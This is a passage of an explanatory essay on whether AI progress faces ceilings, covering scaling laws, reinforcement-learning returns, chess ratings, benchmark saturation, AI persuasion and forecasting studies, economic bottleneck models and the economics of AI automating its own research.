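That rule can't hold forever, because the loss would eventually approach zero, and nobody can predict every word a person will write. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). For a model with *N* adjustable internal numbers that trains on *D* tokens, they estimated the loss as 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28, where 1.69 is the floor. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so a hundred times the computation is enough to train a model ten times larger on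 ten times the data. The table applies the formula to their model, Chinchilla.

| | Chinchilla | With 100 times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Internal numbers (*N*) | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens (*D*) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.084 | 0.038 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

The total loss falls by only 6%, but the part above the floor halves. A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens. The extra computation reduces that number to 6.1, and the floor corresponds to 5.4. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the same data and put the floor at a loss of 1.82. That raises the floor by as much as the extra computation lowers the loss in the table, so the exact figures are uncertain.

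The floor on loss reflects how unpredictable human writing is, and is little guide to the most a model could do. A small change in loss can also accompany a large change in ability. To predict the last line of a long calculation, a model has to do the calculation, but that line is only a few tokens among thousands, so predicting it correctly barely changes the average loss.

### Ord on reinforcement learning

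Since 2024, developers have put more of their computation into reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to right answers. Developers have also let models write out much longer reasoning before answering, which takes more computation each time someone uses the model. Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares the two approaches using charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first model of this kind.

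The charts show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Giving o1 a hundred times as much computation per question raised its score from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times as much RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%.

The pattern is simpler when expressed as odds, meaning right answers per wrong one. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, and going from 33% to 66% multiplies them by about 4. So each tenfold increase in computation quadruples the odds if the developer uses it for longer reasoning, but only doubles them if it goes into RL. If both patterns continued from a starting score of 20%, the scores would be as follows.

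| Increase in computation | Score from longer reasoning | Score from more RL training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 10 times | 50% | 33% |
| 100 times | 80% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 94% | 67% |
| 10,000 times | 98% | 80% |

A later chart covering o1 and its successor o3 allows a rough check. The score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL training. Doubling the odds with each tenfold increase predicts a score of 85%.

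Ord then compares RL with ordinary pre-training on text. Each GPT model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about a hundred times as much pre-training computation as the one before. Other researchers estimate that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in pre-training takes about a thousandfold increase in computation per question. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as longer reasoning for the same gain, Ord estimates that RL would need about a million times as much computation to match one GPT step.

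RL was still worth its cost at first because developers had done so little of it. If RL adds 1% to the cost of training, a tenfold increase adds only another 9 percentage points. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this stage in July 2025. Another millionfold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size. The abstract of *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, the preprint version of the essay, concludes that most further gains from this approach will have to come from longer reasoning, which makes models more expensive to use.

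The estimate of a million is the weakest part of the argument because it multiplies several rough rules. The evidence for RL comes mainly from OpenAI's results on one exam. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so Ord inferred the hundredfold range from the spacing of the marks.

Progress has not slowed since he wrote. Epoch AI combines many tests into a capabilities index, and its page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists a score of 167 for the model, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from September 2024 onwards.

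Ord's ratios could still be right. Developers can enlarge pre-training, let models reason for longer and find better methods, and a steady rise in the index while training computation grows fivefold a year is what diminishing returns to computation would look like. But Ord also suggested that the industry may have lost the ability to turn computation into intelligence and can only give models more time to think. The record since then gives little support to that, though an index of test scores can't fully separate greater intelligence from longer thinking.

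### Chess

Chess programs provide a much longer record. Ed Felten, a computer scientist who wrote the savings-account post for Princeton CITP, plotted their Elo ratings from the 1980s to about 2017. The ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while the hardware and algorithms improved exponentially.

*Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, a forum post, proposes as a general rule that each doubling of resources brings the same gain. Its author once added half a megabyte of memory to an Amiga computer and later added 2,048 megabytes to a Dell. The second upgrade was about 4,000 times as large, but the two felt about equally useful.

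A player rated *d* Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%. If each doubling of computation adds 50 rating points, one doubling gives 57%, which a rival would hardly notice over a few games. Ten doublings, or about a thousand times the computation, add 500 rating points and give 95%.

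Logarithmic returns can determine who wins a contest if one side has far more of the input than the other, but they matter much less between rivals with similar resources.

Felten, by contrast, suggested that if designing better machines is like playing chess, a machine's rate of improvement might rise only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Intelligence at time *T* would then grow like *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line, and there would be no intelligence explosion. He found this plausible but said nobody could be sure.

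In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten answered readers who argued, like Ord, that this progress looks exponential on another scale. He preferred Elo because chess officials had long used it to sort human players into evenly spaced classes. He also pointed out that chess has a ceiling on either scale, because no player can do better than perfect play.

The height of that ceiling follows from how often a player goes wrong:

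1. Suppose a player chooses a worse move than the best available 1% of the time, and each game lasts fifty moves a side.
2. The player then makes one such mistake every two games on average, and Felten assumes that half of the games contain none.
3. Against a perfect opponent, the player draws level in the faultless games and at worst loses all the others, which gives at least 25% of the points.
4. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 25% is about 190 points below the opponent, so perfect play can't be much more than 190 points higher.

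Ken Regan, who studies the quality of chess moves, had used error rates to estimate that perfect play would have a rating of around 3,600. The best programs were then at 3,400 to 3,500 and gaining about 50 points a year, so Felten expected their ratings to level off within a few years. Programs have since passed 3,600 on some computer rating lists, though ratings from different lists are hard to compare.

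The strongest human players have ratings of about 2,850. If Regan's figure is right, a perfect player would be rated 750 points higher and would win almost 99% of the points against them. Chess has a limit, and machines may be close to it, but it is far above the human level.

Near-perfect chess play changed very little outside chess. A reader asked Felten why it was not explosive, when anyone could now make as many machines that played this well as they liked. Felten replied that nobody was making them in huge numbers, because they would make very little difference to human life. The reader answered that copies of a machine equally good at picking stocks or running a company would matter much more.

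### Intelligence as a ratio with a best value

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks intelligence has a ceiling and that people are already close to it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. By this definition, someone who learns a card game in ten minutes is more intelligent than a program that needs a million games, even if the program ends up playing better.

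This kind of ratio can have a best possible value, because a given body of evidence supports only so many conclusions. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and disputes a post in which Chollet says that becoming more intelligent is more like "making the ball rounder" than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further work hardly improves it. Chollet grants that machines have more speed and memory than people, but says people can get most of these advantages from tools.

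Towell offers three objections. The first is that human minds can be near-optimal only for the problems evolution prepared them for, because under the "no free lunch" theorem no learning method is best for every possible problem. This objection is weak because the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, including countless ones in which the past doesn't help predict the future, and the real world is much more orderly.

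Towell's second and better objection is that people can consider only about seven things at once, even with a notebook. Someone can write down 500 variables but still has to think about them a few at a time, and may miss a pattern that involves all of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on interactions among hundreds or thousands of its parts.

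But AlphaFold learned from well over a hundred thousand protein structures that people had already measured. Its success shows that a system can get results beyond human ability without learning efficiently, which is what Chollet means by intelligence. A learner that needs a thousand times as much experience as a person will still learn more if it gets a million times as much. So the results could be far above the human level even if Chollet is right about the ratio.

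The third objection worries Towell most. People are clever enough to build systems whose reasoning they can't follow, and so can't check or steer. Towell says an intelligence that risks its own survival in this way isn't near-optimal. That may be a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that anything could learn more efficiently than people do.

Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, considers possible bounds in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He separates an explosion in speed from an explosion in intelligence, since a mind that runs a thousand times faster reaches the same conclusions sooner. With Shane Legg, he had earlier proposed a measure of intelligence that does have a maximum:

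1. Take every environment that a computer program could produce, such as a maze or a game, and let the agent earn a total reward between 0 and 1 in each.
2. Give each environment the weight 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so simple environments count for more.
3. Multiply each reward by its weight and add up the results.

With a suitable way of writing the programs, the weights add up to at most 1. No reward exceeds 1 either, so no agent can score above 1. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, but it would need unlimited computation, so no real machine could run it.

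The maximum exists partly because the definition caps each reward, much as nobody can win more than 100% of their games. Its existence doesn't show how close people are to it, and nobody can calculate that exactly, because no program can find *K* for every environment.

### Full marks on a test

Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure how efficiently a solver learns. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few examples of a pattern on a coloured grid, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. When Towell wrote, AI systems still scored well below the human level of about 85%, and he accepted the gap as evidence for Chollet's view of people.

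AI systems have since closed that gap. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first version. In March 2026 the foundation released a third version, in which the solver has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. At release, a preview of the same model scored 0.37% on this version.

A test is called saturated when the best scores are close to 100%. It can no longer measure improvement, because a system that can only just solve its problems gets the same score as one that could solve much harder ones. If a mathematician and a bright twelve-year-old both get full marks on a primary school exam, their scores don't show which of them knows more. Mistakes in the answer key can make scores level off even earlier. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect solver gets about 97%.

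The same is now happening to the third version. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The model was the same in both tests, so even a score well below 100% may reflect the set-up as much as the model's ability.

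### How much room people have left

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace guesses that there is a lot of it, but says this isn't obvious and depends on the task.

She sees little room for improvement in tasks people already do perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe, or where they have already gained most of the value. An AI might improve forks faster than human designers do, but if today's forks are 95% as good as they can be, no fork will ever be twice as good. Some problems, possibly including chaotic ones, also become impossible just above the human level.

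She expects more room for improvement where thinking time slows the work or where people use clumsy methods. For example, people can hold only a few digits in their heads, so someone could have predicted before calculators existed that machines would do arithmetic much faster.

Contests also leave plenty of room for one side to beat the other, but winning may add nothing to total value. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, with trials coming out much as before. Chess is a contest of this kind, which helps explain why superhuman play mattered so little.

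Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, approaches the question as an economist would. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he asks how much each extra unit of intelligence adds when everything else stays the same, and lists five things that can hold it back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, however clever the biologist is.
- Data may be missing. Physicists have many theories about particles but too few measurements to choose between them.
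- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- People set rules, and may refuse or be slow to change.
- The laws of physics forbid some things altogether.

Amodei expects these obstacles to slow progress a lot at first and less later, because an intelligent system can look for ways around them, such as designing experiments that need fewer animals or less time. He thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That would be about ten times the usual pace, which is a very large increase but far smaller than the increase in the amount of thinking. He runs a company that sells AI, so he has a reason to be optimistic, though the obstacles he lists count against his own case.

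Chollet gives more weight to such obstacles. He argued in a 2017 essay, which Crivello summarises in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, that our surroundings now limit what we can do more than our brains do. In an interview clip, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he adds that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

Chollet's main evidence, in *The Singularity is not coming*, is the history of science. He argues that science has advanced at a steady rate even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. This has the same problem as Elo ratings, because whether progress looks steady depends on how much more important we judge one discovery to be than another. Even if progress has been steady, it could become much faster if AI increased the supply of researchers far more quickly than universities ever did.

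In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make claims that are easier to test. They argue that in many tasks some error is unavoidable and trained people are already close to the minimum. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

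### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 paid online participants exchanged messages with a person or an AI system without knowing which. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

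To give people a fair chance, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the best tenth. They also hired 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
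|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

Elite debaters did 3.6 points better than random members of the public, and AI beat the debaters by a larger margin, 4.6 points. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

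Most of this advantage seems to come from speed. AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' pace and length, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so returns diminished here too. Tripling the claims added about four points. If the pattern continued, another four points would take well over a hundred claims, or one every seven or eight seconds for fifteen minutes, and few people could read that fast. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier work by Hackenburg and others, which found that factual detail mattered more than using a larger model or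 tailoring messages to the reader.

When AI argued at the same pace as people, it did about as well as the best of them. This may give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, since it is consistent with the idea that skill at arguing has little room to improve beyond that level. But people who use AI to persuade don't have to slow it down, so the limit on skill did not limit the result.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after a median of ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Disclosure may weaken the effect of AI further, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) finds that a chatbot persuades people less when they are told it intends to persuade them. The chatbot in that study relied mostly on accurate claims,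 so false claims alone don't explain why it persuaded people.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence. This is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, because the participants gave up money they could have kept. But giving a few pence to a well-known charity is hardly against a person's interests, so their prediction remains untested in the most important cases, where people would be acting against their interests.

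### Forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing contest in which AI systems and people estimate the chances of future events. Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier contests, and 0.101 for the best AI model. If AI scores kept improving at the same rate, they would match those of superforecasters around the end of 2026.

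Catching up would not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not get meaningfully ahead. To know how far ahead AI could get, we would need to know the best possible score, which is above zero. If an event has a 70% chance given everything anyone could find out, a perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, on average. Nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' 0.081 comes from this kind of uncertainty and how much from their mistakes.

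Even a tiny improvement in accuracy could be worth a lot to someone who makes many forecasts. A gambler with a 52% chance of winning each even-money bet will almost certainly be ahead after 10,000 bets of equal size. Better forecasts of a single election would bring much less benefit if no one could act on them.

### From scored tasks to ordinary work

Chess, persuasion and forecasting are unusual because each has a clear score. Researchers can measure a shift in opinion within minutes, but there is no agreed way to score how well someone manages a hospital or chooses a research topic. The evidence may therefore come mainly from tasks where AI is easiest to train and test.

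An AI's success at one task is also weak evidence that it will succeed at others. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against ranking minds on a single scale from less to more intelligent. They expect AI to be far better than people at some things and worse at others, and to combine unusual insight with mistakes few people would make.

Results can fall short even when the task is nominally the same. *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, includes their example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the company that made it, reported high accuracy in its own checks, but in hospitals the tool missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

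Comparing people offers evidence on whether more intelligence keeps helping in ordinary life, where success has no single score. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris looked for a level of cognitive ability beyond which more stopped helping with education, work, health and other outcomes. They found no good evidence of one in four long-running British and American studies with 48,558 participants.

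*The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* (2023), by Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol, seems to be evidence to the contrary. Among 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a military test, average cognitive ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

The two findings can both be true, because Brown and colleagues looked at how well people do at each level of ability, while Keuschnigg and colleagues looked at how able people are at each wage. If luck and family connections decide who gets the very highest wages, average ability will stop rising with wages at the top, even if more ability still improves a person's prospects.

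Neither result extends safely to AI. People differ from one another much less than a machine might differ from all of them, and even the cleverest people depend on what others have already done. AI Impacts compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. Grace concludes that a machine somewhat cleverer than one person should not be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it.

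Her argument is strongest against a single machine. A company with enough chips could run a hundred thousand copies of its best model, whereas the Manhattan Project could not have hired a hundred thousand people as able as von Neumann in 1943. Even with that many, the project would still have had to wait for factories to enrich the uranium.

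## Economic bottlenecks and the limits they set on growth

The wait for enriched uranium makes it a bottleneck, an input that holds back output because nothing else can easily replace it. A whole economy could be held back in a similar way if AI did some work almost for free but total output still depended on the work it couldn't do. Economists who have modelled this use much the same equations, but some forecast growth hardly faster than today's and others forecast growth faster than any in history.

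### How output can have a ceiling when one input has none

Suppose a consultant takes ten days to write a report, eight for analysis and two for interviews. If software makes the analysis four times as fast, the report takes four days. Even if the analysis takes no time, the interviews still take two days, so the consultant can write at most five reports in the time one used to take.

Economists often describe this kind of production with the formula

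*Y* = [*aA*^ρ + (1−*a*)*B*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the work that AI does, and *B* is everything else. If *A* and *B* both start at 1, then *Y* does too, and *a* is the share of total costs spent on AI's work. The number ρ describes how easily one kind of work replaces the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). An elasticity of 0.5 means that when AI's work becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, firms use only about 0.5% more of it for each unit of other work.

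The consultant's report corresponds to ρ = −1, or σ = 0.5. The ceiling follows in three steps:

1. With ρ = −1, the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(*a*/*A* + (1−*a*)/*B*).
2. As *A* grows without limit, *a*/*A* shrinks towards zero.
3. Output therefore approaches *B*/(1−*a*).

If *B* stays at 1, output can reach at most five times its starting level when *a* = 0.8, and twenty times when *a* = 0.95. Most of the gain comes early. When *a* = 0.8, ten times as much AI work multiplies output by 3.6, and a hundred times as much multiplies it by 4.8.

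For other values of σ below 1, the ceiling is (1/(1−*a*))^(σ/(1−σ)), which changes enormously with σ.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Most that output can multiply if *a* = 0.8 | If *a* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 125 | 8,000 |
| 0.9 | about 2 million | about 500 billion |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling |

If σ is below 1, a ceiling exists, but a ceiling of 2 million would make little difference to anyone alive today.

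The ceiling disappears if the inputs can replace each other easily enough, which in the formula means that σ is at least 1. For example, an engineering firm with unlimited computer simulations might need very few physical prototypes. The ceiling also disappears, whatever the value of σ, if AI can supply *B* as well, because output grows tenfold when *A* and *B* both do. If software could do the consultant's interviews by telephone, the two-day minimum would no longer apply.

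### Weak links in the economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds on a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which treated AI as a further stage of automation. When machines make an industry's products cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and industries that improve slowly take up more of the economy. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease. For example, American farmers produce far more per worker than a century ago, but farming is now only about 1% of the economy, so doubling its productivity again would add little to total output. Aghion and his co-authors concluded that the slow-improving industries may hold back growth, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated both the production of goods and the research behind them.

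Jones and Tonetti call the essential tasks that improve slowly "weak links". They estimate how much GDP would rise if AI did a fixed set of tasks with infinite productivity, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Software is about 2% of American GDP, and infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1%. If AI did all the mental work that people could do remotely, which they put at a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than a fifth.

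These small figures assume that the people whose tasks AI has taken over do nothing else, so the amount of other work stays fixed. If all the people and other resources used for those tasks moved to the remaining two thirds of the economy, and were as productive there as those already in it, the amount of other work would grow by half. Output would then rise by nearly 80%. With 95% of tasks automated, the same change raises the ceiling from 3.6 times present output to about 72 times. Not every programmer could become a good nurse, so the true figures probably lie between these two cases.

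Jones and Tonetti's fuller model does let workers move. In each task, firms use either people or machines, whichever is cheaper. New ideas improve machines, which leads firms to automate more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti set the speed of this process by estimating how it has gone since 1950. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks after 1950, they would have lost an estimated 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023.

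The estimates depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one over the decades. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Two simulations with the model differ in how fast machines improve. If machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the real economy's rate, and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income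 means only that the model stops applying at some earlier date.

In the slower version, it makes no visible difference for 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks will always need people. Over this century, how fast machines take over tasks may matter more than whether they ever take over the last few.

Critics have mostly disputed the speed of change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog reply to Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because its author expects automation to come much sooner than Jones does. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the weight economists give to weak links explains most of the gap between their forecasts and those of people who run AI companies.

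### Other forecasts, and the assumption that divides them

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on growth. According to Jones and Tonetti, he suggested that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the following decade to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. He roughly multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would take on by the cost saving on each. With round numbers, a 15% saving on 5% of the economy comes to 0.75% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade. Acemoglu's figure depends on a forecast of how much firms will automate in ten years, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if AI could do most jobs.

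Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. In Restrepo's slides, the amount of each kind of work done equals the human labour spent on it, plus the computing power spent on it divided by the computing power needed per unit of work. Because these two terms are added together, computers can replace people entirely in any task.

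As computing power grows in this model, the economy automates every task that would otherwise hold growth back. Output then grows in step with computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Nobody earns more than it would cost to have computers do the same work. People may still do some jobs, but only ones that growth doesn't depend on.

Chips and electricity still limit growth in Restrepo's economy. His assumption is also a strong one, because much valuable work is physical. A computer can't change a dressing or rewire a house without a robot, and building robots takes factories and materials.

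Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, ask whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Their main argument is about returns to scale. Doubling both workers and machines can roughly double output. If some of the workers do research, technology improves as well, so output more than doubles. Rich countries don't turn extra income into more people, which prevents a cycle of accelerating growth. But a company could spend its profits on more AI workers, who would earn the money for still more.

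"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" considers nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it, partly because it is unclear how strictly governments would regulate AI or how tight the physical bottlenecks would be.

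These forecasts differ mainly in how soon, if ever, machines will be able to do every essential task more cheaply than people. In all of these models, output is limited if some essential task always needs a person and little can replace that task. If machines can do everything, that limit disappears, and growth depends on how fast more machines can be built.

It is hard to say which tasks are essential. Jones and Tonetti list running a kindergarten, comforting a patient with dementia through the night and playing professional sport among the jobs that people might keep for decades. Sport may always need human players, but an economy could grow a thousandfold without any more of it. Care for the sick is a better candidate for an essential task, because people might well feel that a thousand times more of everything else would not make up for too few nurses.

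A ceiling on output would not limit the damage AI could do. Jones (2026) says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the large gains but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can stop a whole chain. Someone using AI to hack the financial system could cause enormous losses even if AI had barely raised GDP.

### When AI does the research

AI companies might be able to automate their own research before anyone automates the wider economy. Suppose AI systems running on a fixed number of chips do all the work of improving AI software. When they make the software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest ideas have now been used, so the next doubling takes more work.

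The outcome depends on what economists call the return to research, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for problems getting harder, and each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

The equation behind this, which Ord takes from the economics of growth, makes the percentage growth rate of efficiency *A* proportional to *L*^λ/*A*^β. *L* is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When the researchers are AI systems on fixed chips, *L* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β) and *r* is λ/β. (Ord himself uses *r* for the exponent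 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year. If β is 0.3, then *r* is 2 and each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. In the model, infinitely many doublings would then happen within about five years and four months. In reality, as Ord argues, every loop of improvement must take at least some minimum time. If β is 0.9, then *r* is about 0.67 and each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before.

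One can estimate *r* by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that both roughly tripled each year, which makes *r* about 1. It also lists other estimates of software progress, which would imply the following values of *r* if research effort did triple each year.

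| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pre-training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 |

The figures lie on both sides of 1, so past progress can't tell us whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down.

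AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether today's partial help is enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index:

1. On past trends, one extra point on the index takes about 15% more effective compute.
2. With *r* at about 1, raising software efficiency by 15% takes about 15% more research effort.
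3. So if one extra point of capability raises research effort by at least 15%, it leads to at least one more point, and the loop sustains itself.

One test of whether the productivity gain reaches 15% per index point uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude had made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

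They say the fourfold figure is probably too high, and that a true figure of two would make the gain only about 4% per point. But if *r* is 2.1, as in the last row of the table, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% gain would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

### Whether a fixed supply of chips would stop the loop

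AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other training. If extra researchers can't make up for missing experiments, the bottleneck formula applies to the laboratory, and the number of experiments limits what AI researchers discover, however many of them a company runs.

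In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, using data on staff, wages, computing power and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. That implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so clever researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by designing better experiments or running smaller ones.

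But a company that works on larger models may also need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-full-size experiments a company could run, rather than its raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

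Both results come from the same 27 yearly observations of four companies, so each is only weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This amounts to assuming each company could always run the same number of near-full-size experiments, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

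The number of chips might also limit how much a better method helps. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past software improvements have helped large models far more than small ones. In the extreme case they describe, a new method helps only if the developer has enough computing power to use it. If the number of chips then stopped growing, progress would eventually stop, however good the methods became. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models simply because companies kept building larger ones. If chips ran short, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work on small models.

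Some parts of the software also have limited room to improve, such as how fully a program uses its chips. AI might make the parts that are easy to check much more efficient, but progress would then slow because the remaining parts still depend on people. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt".

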